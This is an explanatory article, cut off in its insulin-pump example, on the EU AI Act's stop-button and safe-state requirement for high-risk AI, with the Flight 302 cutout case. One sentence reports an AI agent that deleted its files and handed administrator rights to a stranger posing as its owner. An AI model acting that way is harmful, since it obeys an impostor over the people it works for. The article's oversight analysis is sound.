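# Stop buttons and halting in a safe state for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

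## Which AI systems must have a stop function, who must provide it, and from when?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, leaves most systems nearly free of duties, and places its strictest design requirements on systems it classes as "high-risk". One of these requirements, in Article 14 on human oversight, is that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it while it runs.

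Suppose an employer uses AI software to sort job applications. A recruiter notices that it has begun to reject almost every applicant with a gap in their work history, and that it automatically sends the rejection emails every hour. She can overrule single decisions by hand, but she needs to stop the software before the next batch goes out, without losing the applications it is processing. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, so Article 14 covers her problem.

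The stop requirement is in Article 14(4)(e), and almost every phrase of it is disputed. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows the system "to come to ...".

The company that built the sorter is the provider. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes providers as developers and deployers as users. That is close enough for most purposes, but a firm that commissions software and sells it under its own brand is a provider even if it wrote none of the code, and an employer that builds its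 own sorter is both provider and deployer. The recruiter is the overseer. The Act has no single word for this role and refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

### How firm the duty is

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can, where technically feasible, build measures into the system before selling it. It can also identify measures for the deployer to put in place, either instead of or in addition to the built-in ones.

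For the CV sorter, a built-in measure might be a pause control on the recruiter's screen. A measure left to the deployer might be a page in the manual that tells the employer's IT staff how to cut the sorter off from the mail server. Article 14(3) allows both. It is doubtful that the manual page alone would give the recruiter the ability described in point (e), because that ability has to belong to the person overseeing the system. The recruiter would have to send a support ticket to another department, which might not act in time.

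Paragraph 4 lists five abilities: understanding and monitoring the system, staying alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), interpreting the output correctly, disregarding or reversing that output, and stopping the system. The provider must provide for all five only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every high-risk AI system must have a stop button.

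The lawmakers wrote a stricter rule in the next paragraph of the article, which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The only exception is for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, when EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. The stop function is instead required "as appropriate", so that duty varies with the circumstances.

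The case for leaving out a stop control weakens as a system does more by itself, since paragraph 3 ties the measures to the level of autonomy. If a credit-scoring program returns one number whenever a bank clerk asks for it and does nothing in between, the provider could argue with some force that a stop control would add nothing to the clerk's ability to ignore the number. That argument is already somewhat weaker for a sorter that sends emails every hour. For an AI system that steers a surgical instrument, it is hard to see how a provider could defend leaving the stop out.

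### Two routes into the high-risk class

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the classification rules.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, remote biometric identification, and safety components of critical infrastructure such as transport. Classification depends heavily on what the provider says the system is for. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the first steps are to settle whether the software is an AI system at all and what intended purpose the provider has specified.

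A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of a few limited tasks, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, and so would not need a stop function. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it before the system goes on the market and must register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants from their personal histories almost certainly does so.

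Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of those laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an independent body checks the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, adds two factory examples, an autonomous anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people near a machine.

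*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a "safety component" in July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count. For example, a robot arm's camera system for detecting human hands is a safety component, but a program that reorders the arm's tasks to save electricity is not, unless a fault in it could hurt somebody. The amendment also excludes products that need a third-party check solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio spectrum.

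### Medical devices, machines and vehicles

Whether Article 14 applies directly to a product depends on which section of Annex I covers it. Under Section A, the Act's requirements bind the provider directly, and the assessment that the product must pass anyway also covers those requirements. Under Section B, the only parts of the Act that apply directly are the classification rule, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and the closing articles, most of which amend other EU laws. The oversight requirements apply to these products only once they are written into the law of their own sector.

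Medical devices are in Section A. If the AI in a surgical robot is high-risk, Article 14(4)(e) will directly require its provider to give the surgeon a stop function. The Omnibus could still change this, because it requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under a power the lawmakers have given it) by 2 August 2027. These must specify where the duties in Articles 9 to 15, among others, may give way to a Section A law that already protects people equally well. Orrick gives the deadline as 2 August 2028, but the Regulation itself sets the earlier date.

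Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when EU lawmakers moved it to Section B so that manufacturers would not have to meet two overlapping laws for one machine. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Those acts must ensure that the "relevant requirements" of the AI Act's high-risk chapter "are reflected". Point (e) should be among them, though the Commission is not obliged to copy its wording. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, and that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Machinery law's own emergency-stop rules, which have existed for decades, cover machines in the meantime. The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

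The European Parliament had proposed going further and moving every product law from Section A to Section B, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. Article 14 would then no longer have applied directly to medical devices either.

Road vehicles have been in Section B from the start, along with trains, ships' equipment and aircraft. When the Commission makes further rules on AI safety components under these sectors' laws, it only has to take the high-risk requirements "into account". The Omnibus added the same wording to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation regulation. This duty has no deadline, and it is weaker than the one for machinery, where the Commission must produce the rules by a fixed date and keep the level of protection consistent with the Act. A passenger in a self-driving car therefore cannot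 rely on Article 14(4)(e), and may not be able to rely on an equivalent in August 2028 either.

### The dates

As of October 2026, no provider is yet legally required to supply the stop function in Article 14. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The Omnibus postponed both dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on its own finding that the standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates.

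| AI system | Place in the Act | How the stop requirement reaches it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV sorter, exam scorer, credit scorer | Annex III | Article 14 directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a medical device | Annex I, Section A | Article 14 directly, unless a delegated act limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine | Annex I, Section B | Delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
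| Safety component of a car or aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Sector rules that take the Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |

The wording of Article 14 came through the Omnibus untouched. What changed is when it applies, and to which products.

Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly after that date. The test applies to a type and model, not to each copy, so if the sorter's provider lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it may keep selling identical copies for years without adding a stop function. Factory equipment could stay unchanged for a long time, but software changes more often. A provider that retrains or rebuilds its sorter will probably lose the exemption sooner, although the Regulation does not define how big a change has to be.

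The Act sets a separate date of 2 August 2030 for public authorities. This is better read as the end of the exemption for old systems they use, because the sentence that sets the date is in the paragraph on systems already on the market and begins "In any case". On that reading, a newly designed system that a welfare office buys in 2028 must comply from the outset. The law firm Cooley instead presents the date as an extended deadline for any high-risk system intended for public authorities.

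### The Act's other stops

Several other provisions of the Act also bring AI systems to a stop and are easily mistaken for the stop function, but they differ in who stops the system.

Article 15(4), on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults, and the means can include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75, one of the Act's explanatory clauses, describes mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation, without anyone pressing a button, when it meets certain anomalies or leaves preset boundaries. A CV sorter that freezes when its rejection rate doubles overnight has a useful fail-safe, but the recruiter still needs to be able to stop it herself when it fails in ways the designers did not foresee.

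Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and to tell the provider and the authorities. Article 14 gives the recruiter the ability to stop the sorter but does not specify when she must. The duty to suspend falls on her employer and concerns continued use of the system, so management may decide whether to suspend use at a meeting rather than within minutes.

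Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps further copies off the market, while a recall covers copies that customers already have. For software that runs on the provider's own servers, disabling could mean switching it off for every employer at once, whatever they are doing with it at the time. Article 20 does not mention a safe state.

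Under Articles 79 to 83, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and can restrict or prohibit it if the provider does not act. The European Union's amending Regulation now gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Other authorities remain responsible for AI systems related to Annex I products. If the sorter's provider had built it on its own language model, the AI Office could take the sorter off the market after notifying the national authorities concerned. It could also fine the provider up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it failed to obey.

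## What do "stop button", "similar procedure" and "halt" mean in the Act?

Article 14(4)(e) is thirty-five words long in English, and the Act defines none of its key terms. No court has ruled on a breach of it, because it does not bind providers until December 2027. For now, anyone building or buying a stop function has to rely on the wording, the drafting history and a small amount of commentary, including one guide from a national authority.

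### How the wording changed

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), appears to have required a stop button or similar procedure without mentioning a safe state, so a provider could have complied by cutting the power.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), its summary of the vote. These amendments appear to have added the requirement that the system can halt in a safe state, and an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk or harm the system's performance.

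The final Act kept the safe state and dropped the exception. The exception is already missing from an undated, unofficial copy of a late draft, which still uses "user" for the deployer in several places and has a stray comma in point (e). Since the language had not yet been tidied, the negotiators probably removed the exception deliberately, and not as a drafting correction. Anyone relying on this history in a dispute should first check the exact words in the amendments that the European Parliament (2024) printed in the EU's Official Journal, and in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), which sets the Commission, Council and Parliament texts side by side.

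The lawmakers may have deleted Parliament's exception because they rejected the idea that some systems should go without a stop. On that reading, a provider cannot leave out the control because it expects people to misuse it. Or they may have thought the exception redundant. The halt must end in a safe state and the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider whose system becomes more dangerous when people interfere can already argue for leaving out the stop. Negotiators also drop clauses as part of a bargain, without agreeing on a reason.

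The deletion probably matters more for performance than for risk. The purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, so it would be strange to read point (e) as demanding a control that predictably increases it. Performance has no similar protection elsewhere in the article. Suppose the provider of the CV sorter shows that its software picks better candidates than recruiters do, and argues that a stop control would only let people make hiring worse. That might have been a defence under Parliament's text, but it is a weak one under the final text, because good average performance does not help applicants when the sorter malfunctions.

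### Stopping the system and overriding an output

Under point (d) of the same paragraph, overseers must also be able to decide, in a particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The recruiter uses point (d) when she restores an applicant whom the sorter rejected, and point (e) when she stops the next batch of emails from going out. She may need to do both, because the sorter keeps running with the same fault after she restores one applicant, and stopping it does not restore anyone it has already rejected.

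AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 as practical help until European standards are ready. AESIA treats point (e) as an additional specification of point (d) that goes as far as requiring a way to deactivate the system.

How much point (e) adds depends on when a person gets involved. AESIA distinguishes "human in the loop" systems, in which a person validates every action before it takes effect, from "human on the loop" systems, which act by themselves and let a person reverse the action later. It usually recommends human in the loop for high-risk uses. In one of its examples, software proposes an amount of social aid for a family and an official approves or changes it. If the official stops approving, no money moves, so the power to refuse an output comes close to a power to stop the system. By contrast, when the sorter sends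 its own rejections every hour, applicants have already received them by the time the recruiter reads them.

### "Intervene or interrupt"

Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation "or" interrupt it. A provider might therefore think it can offer only intervention, such as a slider that makes the sorter less strict, and give the recruiter no way to halt the sorter.

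The word "or" supports this provider. A small adjustment may also be better than a halt when it removes the danger and halting would only cause delay.

However, the sentence describes what the overseer can do. On this reading, the "or" gives the overseer a choice, and the provider must make both options available, just as a hotel that promises guests they can take the stairs or the lift must have both. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of the rules for halting running systems, quotes recital 73 of the Act, which supports this reading. Under the recital, the overseer should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene" or to stop the system if it does not perform as intended. A person makes those decisions while the system is in use. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but it can settle which of two readings the lawmakers intended.

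The provider's reading would also mean that point (e) adds little. An overseer can already reject outputs under point (d), and if any adjustable setting satisfied point (e), the stop button, the similar procedure and the safe state would be optional. The better view is that a provider who offers only intervention needs a reason why interruption would be inappropriate or disproportionate for that system.

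### What has to end in a safe state

The words about the safe state must cover the stop button as well as the "similar procedure". English grammar permits a narrower reading, in which they describe only the procedure. A provider could then fit a button that freezes a surgical arm inside a patient, and would have to ensure a safe state only if it chose a procedure instead. No sensible purpose explains such a rule. The singular verb "allows" doesn't settle the question, because it is correct on either reading. EU legislation is also equally authentic in all the Union's official languages, so a court would not decide the question on an English verb ending.

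Point (e) probably does not require an intervention to leave the system in a safe state, because many interventions do not halt the system. When the recruiter makes the sorter less strict, for example, it keeps running, so the words "come to a halt" do not apply. The argument against this reading is that oversight exists to reduce risk under Article 14(2), and an intervention that leaves the system more dangerous defeats that purpose. On either reading, the provider must deal with the dangers of an intervention in its risk management under Article 9, which AESIA links to Article 14(2). The provider also cannot avoid the safe-state requirement by relabelling an interruption, so a control that brings the sorter to a standstill must meet it even if the control is called "suspend outputs".

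The verb "allows" is weaker than "ensures", so a provider could argue that its control complies if an overseer who follows the steps correctly reaches a safe state, for instance by pressing pause and waiting for the current batch to finish before closing the program. That argument is reasonable for slow systems but weaker when the overseer has less time to act, because a frightened person may not wait. A provider can avoid the problem by building the sequence into the control, so that one press starts it and the software completes the remaining steps. The Act does not define "safe state".

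### How much must halt, and for how long

The control must halt "the system", and the sorter has several parts: a model that ranks applicants, a database of applications and a program that sends emails. If the recruiter's control pauses only the emails, applicants stop receiving wrongful rejections, but the model keeps ranking and her colleagues may keep reading the rankings. On a literal reading, the system has not halted.

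Read literally, "halt" would also mean shutting down the database. Applications might then be lost, which is hardly a safe state. "Halt" makes more sense if it means that the system stops performing the function that makes it high-risk, while whatever keeps people and records safe continues. On that view, the database may stay on, but pausing only the emails is not enough, because the system would still be ranking applicants, which is the high-risk function.

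Perez explains why the word is harder to apply to agents, AI systems that act through other programs and accounts. Someone might halt an agent at any of at least six places, including the model, its connections to tools, the servers and the power supply, and several companies may control them. Stopping the model, for instance, may not stop instructions it has already issued.

Under point (e), the overseer can "interrupt" the system, which ordinarily means a break that may end, unlike a withdrawal or recall by the provider. A control that permanently erased the sorter's configuration would go further than point (e) requires. The overseer's power also seems to be limited to the deployer's own use of the system. If a hundred employers rent the same sorter from the same servers, the recruiter needs to be able to stop it for her employer, but nothing in Article 14 suggests that she should be able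 to stop it for the others.

Point (e) sets no time limit either. AESIA asks for "immediate deactivation", which is stricter than the article's requirement that the system "come to a halt". The difference is small for the sorter but can be large for a machine in motion. A provider that follows the guide should read "immediate" to mean that the stopping sequence begins at once, because otherwise the guide would conflict with the safe state it is meant to help providers reach. AESIA quotes "safe state" from the article without explaining it, but it says the duty to provide deactivation allows for a business continuity plan to restore the process.

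### Can a written procedure or a phone call count?

The Act accepts a "similar procedure" in place of a stop button, so it does not require a physical or on-screen button. AESIA reads point (e) as requiring a "mechanism for deactivating the system and/or an associated procedure". Its list of documents that providers should prepare likewise includes manuals describing the mechanism, the procedure or both by which the deployer can interrupt the system. Taken literally, "and/or" means that a written procedure alone is enough.

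The word "similar" limits which procedures count. A procedure has to resemble a stop button in the ways that matter, so the person who sees the problem must be able to use it without anyone's permission, and it must work soon after she uses it. A one-page instruction telling the recruiter to open the administration screen and revoke the sorter's access to the mail server could pass this test if she has the password herself. AESIA is not quite consistent here, because it later says that the system "must have a mechanism that allows its immediate deactivation", with no alternative. The two statements fit together if the procedure is a set of steps for using a mechanism that already works, and not a substitute for one.

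A call to the provider's support desk is harder to defend. The recruiter would be asking somebody else to stop the system, and that person might want to investigate first. If the desk closes at six and the sorter sends emails through the night, it could keep sending them for hours after the call. The arrangement is easiest to defend when harm is slow and the desk has promised to act. Suppose an exam board uses AI to score papers but releases no results for two weeks, and the provider guarantees to halt scoring within an hour of a call from the board's named overseer. The overseer then has effective control, at least on paper. The provider should expect to have to show that the desk does halt the system on request, with no discretion to refuse.

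### Can a provider leave the stop out altogether?

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" suggest that some providers can leave out the deactivation mechanism, but AESIA wants one at every level of autonomy, including in systems where a person approves every action.

The wording of paragraph 4 gives that stricter view some support. The qualifying phrase applies to all five abilities listed there, and the first is the ability to understand the system's capacities and limits. Every overseer of a high-risk system needs some understanding of it. If proportionality adjusts only how much understanding a person needs, it might also adjust only how elaborate the stop is. Even a credit scorer would then need a stop, though a simpler one than a surgical robot's.

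However, "as appropriate" in ordinary legal drafting covers whether to do something as well as how to do it. The late draft had the longer phrase "proportionate to the circumstances", and the final text still allows for cases where a stop adds nothing. AESIA does not discuss the qualifying words when it states its rule, and its non-binding guide cannot remove them from the Regulation. Still, a Spanish provider would be unwise to ignore the supervising agency's opinion.

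In practice the disagreement affects few systems. The excuse is most plausible for a system like the credit scorer, which the user can halt by closing the window. If closing the window counts as a "similar procedure", the provider complies on either view and need only describe it in the manual. Perez notes that if a provider still decides against a stop, its technical documentation must assess the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, and that authorities can restrict, prohibit or recall the system if the documentation is missing.

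### Who may press, on what evidence, and when may the system restart?

Perez mainly criticises lawmakers for requiring providers to build the control without writing a matching rule for its use. The Act leaves open what evidence justifies a halt, what expertise the decision requires, and what happens if the stop comes too late or proves unjustified. No public authority can use the control. Perez cites two other legal scholars, Melanie Fink and Lena Enqvist, as identifying the same gap. Enqvist objects that the Act "vests much trust in providers".

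Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance, from statutes to company policies, to see whether other lawmakers had done better. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to a system in operation. These counts make the law look weaker than it is, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and another eleven are technical standards, international principles and company commitments, most of which are not binding. Comparing the three laws that apply to a running system is more useful.

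| Law | Who can stop the running system | What justifies the stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer | Not specified in the article |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer, by suspending use | Reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The developer, provider or user, when the head of a central government agency requests it | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
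| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider; a state agency can also require a temporary suspension | A serious incident |

The South Korean and Vietnamese laws specify a trigger and give public bodies a role. Neither law defines a safe state, and Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence.

The criticism goes too far on the question of who may press the button. Article 14 identifies them as the people to whom the deployer has assigned oversight, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer who must ask her manager before pressing the button arguably lacks that authority. However, the Act doesn't protect her if she stops the sorter in good faith and turns out to be wrong. It also doesn't specify how the system should recognise her command.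 Perez describes a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

The reply to Perez is that a general law should not settle questions of evidence and restarting, because the Act covers both exam-scoring systems and surgical robots, and one trigger could not suit both. The provider must explain the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and the deployer can write its own rules for its staff. AESIA expects a documented governance procedure, trained overseers and a plan for restoring the process after deactivation. In medicine and machinery, sector law and long professional practice supply much of the remaining detail.

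This reply is convincing for a hospital but much less so for an employer using the CV sorter. Few sector rules cover when a human resources department may put screening software back into service. The employer depends on the provider's account of what went wrong, since it usually cannot inspect the model. The deployer's duty to suspend has a similar weakness, because it concerns risks that arise when the deployer follows instructions written by the provider.

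The duty can also fall on a company that lacks the means to carry it out. Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, normally becomes the provider. The original company may still run the model on its own servers, but it now owes the new provider mainly information, technical access and help with proving conformity. Perez points out that none of this is aimed at stopping the system. A recruitment agency that rebrands the sorter would therefore owe its customers a stop function that works on another company's servers, and would need a contract to secure that company's cooperation.

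Perez describes a restart that no statutory procedure governed. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users after a US government order barred foreign nationals from accessing them. Anthropic trained a filter against the security weakness that the government had cited, and access returned in stages until 1 July. The two sides still tied the restart to a specific repair. The recruiter has no assurance that a repair will come before a restart. If she stops the sorter at ten and her manager restarts it at eleven with the same fault, Article 14 gives her no ground for objecting, though she can press the button again. Her employer may be in breach of Article 26(5) if it has reason to see a risk, but that article does not specify when a suspension may end.

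## What counts as a safe state?

Engineers used the term "safe state" long before it appeared in Article 14. It comes from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a light sensor that stops a factory press when a hand comes near has to work to protect anyone, whereas a fence around the press protects workers without having to detect or stop anything. Functional safety standards do not determine what the AI Act means, but they provide much of the detail it leaves out.

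### Two engineering definitions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electronic systems. The draft text of its first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or "equipment under control", is the machine, plant or device that the electronics operate, and safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. A press is therefore in a safe state when people are prepared to accept the risk it still poses. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, lists almost the same definition from two related standards, one for process plants and one for motor drives.

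ISO 26262, which covers the electronics in road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, that carries no "unreasonable level of risk" (ISO, 2018). It gives switching the system off as an example, but only for systems that are not fault tolerant, meaning they cannot keep working with a fault.

Neither definition requires zero risk. The AI Act doesn't either, since Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to a level it can judge acceptable.

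The engineering definitions are too narrow for the Act in two respects. ISO 26262 uses the term "safe state" only for what happens after a failure, but an overseer may need to stop a system in which nothing has broken. For example, a CV sorter that rejects applicants with career gaps may be correctly reproducing a pattern in its training data. Both standards also count only physical injury and damage to health as harm, so a sorter that wrongly rejected a thousand people would be considered safe under either. Article 14(2) also protects fundamental rights, so a safe state under the Act must protect them too, but doing this in software that only handles records raises problems that these standards never had to solve.

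### Whose state has to be safe?

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) reviews how engineers use "fail-safe" and related terms and finds that the definitions conflict. Most publications treat the safe state as a condition of the system or component being analysed. A few mean a condition in which the vehicle and its occupants are safe. Kopetz, a writer on real-time computing cited in the paper, assigns the safe state to the object that the computer controls, not to the computer.

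The difference matters because many components are designed to be "fail-silent", meaning they stop producing output when they fail. A brake controller that goes silent has failed as designed, but the car is in serious danger unless something else can apply the brakes.

Point (e) requires "the system" to come to a halt in a safe state, so a provider could argue that it complies if its software closes without errors. Kopetz's view fits the purpose of oversight better, because people can be hurt by the state in which the program leaves a machine, dose or decision, but not by the program's internal condition alone.

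### Flight 302: a halt without a safe state

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX with 157 people on board, left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but the crew's attempt to stop it shows that a stop can work and still leave people in danger.

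MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The angle of the stabiliser, known as the trim, determines whether the aircraft tends to climb or dive when the pilots leave the controls alone. Higher numbers on the trim scale mean more nose-up. Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders:

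| Time (UTC) | Event | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:38 | Take-off; shortly afterwards the left sensor jumps to 74.5 degrees while the right one stays near 15 | 5.6 units |
| 05:40:00 | First automatic nose-down command, lasting nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilots trim nose-up with the electric switches | 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Second automatic nose-down command | 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots trim nose-up again | 2.3 |
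| 05:40:35 | First officer calls for the cutout switches, which disable the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | Third automatic nose-down command; the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |

The last line shows that the stop function worked, because the automatic system gave a command and the trim did not move. But the trim had been at 4.6 units before the first automatic command, and the halt left it at 2.3, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control columns to hold the nose up. Over the next two and a half minutes the trim fell to 2.1, and the airspeed on the captain's side rose from about 305 knots to about 340, the aircraft's maximum operating speed.

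The 737 has a cockpit wheel for moving the stabiliser by hand. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the voice transcript in the final accident report, in which both pilots strained at the wheel and said it was not working. The Independent attributes this to the aircraft's very high speed. The crew then restored electrical power to use the trim switches, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed at 05:44 and everyone on board died.

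The cutout switches disabled the pilots' own electric trim along with MCAS, so stopping the faulty automation also took away their easiest way to undo what it had done. If they had trimmed further nose-up before cutting the power, they would probably have had much less to correct by hand. But they had only seconds to work that out, with several warnings sounding.

AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* notes that it is unclear why the trim kept slipping after the cutout, and whether the first officer meant the wheel or the electric switches when he offered to trim "manually". BEA (2023), the French investigators, agreed with their Ethiopian colleagues about the part MCAS played but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS activated. These open questions don't change the point about the halt, which is that the crew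 disabled the automation and the aircraft was still in a condition they could not correct.

The IEC draft allows for cases like this. According to a note to its definition, some safe states exist only while somebody or something keeps controlling the equipment, for a short time or indefinitely. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, an engineer's blog post, similarly notes in passing that the typical safe state for an overspeeding motor is to stop it, "unless it's a flying airplane".

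Point (e) can cover such cases if a halt only has to end the high-risk function. An AI flight controller could then halt while a simpler controller or a pilot flew the aircraft. But a state that relies on a pilot is safe only if the pilot can do the job, which can take more physical strength than two people have, as it did on flight 302.

### How much time there is

A safe state helps only if the system reaches it before the harm occurs. Engineers work with the process safety time, which is roughly the time between a dangerous failure and the harm if nobody intervenes. Sources differ on when it ends. In the IEC 61508 wording that Analog Devices quotes, it ends when the protective action must be complete. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a short definition from an engineering users' association, ends it at the hazardous event. The two definitions give nearly the same time for a motor that stops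 at once. For a chemical reactor that keeps heating after the valves close, the first gives a shorter time, which is safer to plan with.

Only part of this time is available for stopping. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a trade magazine, counts the response time of an automatic protection system from when a measurement reaches the preset trip point, by which time the upset is already under way. Similarly, ISO 26262 requires that in vehicles the time to detect a fault plus the time to react to it be less than the time in which the fault can cause a hazardous event.

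For a stop function, detection time includes the time a person takes to notice the fault. Suppose the CV sorter develops its fault at 9:05 and the next batch of rejections goes out at 10:00, which gives a process safety time of 55 minutes. If the recruiter notices the fault at 9:50, she has ten minutes left to stop the sorter. A procedure in which the IT department halts it within half an hour of a request would then be too slow, even though half an hour is less than the process safety time. A pause button on her own screen would still work.

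When a vehicle cannot reach a safe state directly or in time, ISO 26262 allows "emergency operation", a temporary mode that keeps people safe until the vehicle reaches one. The designer must specify how long this mode can last without unreasonable risk. Keeping an aircraft flying until it reaches a runway is a similar case.

### A test for a safe state

The definitions and the accident together suggest six questions that a provider should be able to answer about any state it calls safe.

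1. Which hazards is the state safe from? Stolte and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, for which a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. An electric door lock that opens when the power fails is safe in a fire, and no help against a burglar.
2. In which situation? ISO 26262 defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation, such as driving at high speed or parking on a slope. A car with its brakes released may be harmless on level ground and will roll away on the slope.
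3. For whom? A driverless car that stops in the fast lane may have protected its passengers from a steering fault, but it has created a new danger for the drivers behind.
4. For how long? ISO 26262 gives a name, the maximum time to repair, to the period for which a system can maintain a safe state that does not last indefinitely. A ventilator running on its battery is the obvious example.
5. Can the system get there in time, counting from when somebody is likely to notice the problem?
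6. Does the state hold without the part that failed, and without anything that the stop itself disables?

The cutout on flight 302 fails several of these. It stopped further automatic commands but did not correct the trim that earlier commands had left. It might have been enough at a lower speed. It also disabled a working component that the crew needed.

The fourth question also covers how the system leaves the safe state. Some authors whom Stolte and colleagues review insist that a fail-safe system must stay in its safe state until somebody takes an additional step, such as an external reset. Otherwise a sorter could resume sending emails as soon as its rejection rate looked normal again. A deliberate reset is not enough by itself, because the fault may still be there, as it was when Flight 302's crew deliberately restored the power.

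### Worked example: an insulin pump

One of the two running examples in AESIA's guide is a smart insulin pump, invented for teaching. The AI proposes a dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it, and the patient then refills the pump and administers the dose. One danger in the guide is that the device physically fails and misreads the patient's blood, so the system proposes the wrong dose. The guide does not specify what state the pump should be in after somebody deactivates the system.

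In AESIA's design, stopping the AI mainly means that the doctor does not receive the next proposal and can choose a dose without it. Choosing a safe state is harder for a pump whose software adjusts the dose every few minutes without a doctor's approval. People with diabetes already use pumps that adjust themselves, although AESIA thinks a pump needs a doctor's approval because a wrong dose immediately affects the patient's health. The analysis below borrows its method from general functional safety. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of IEC 61508, does not apply as a general standard to medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series, so a real manufacturer would work mainly from medical rules.

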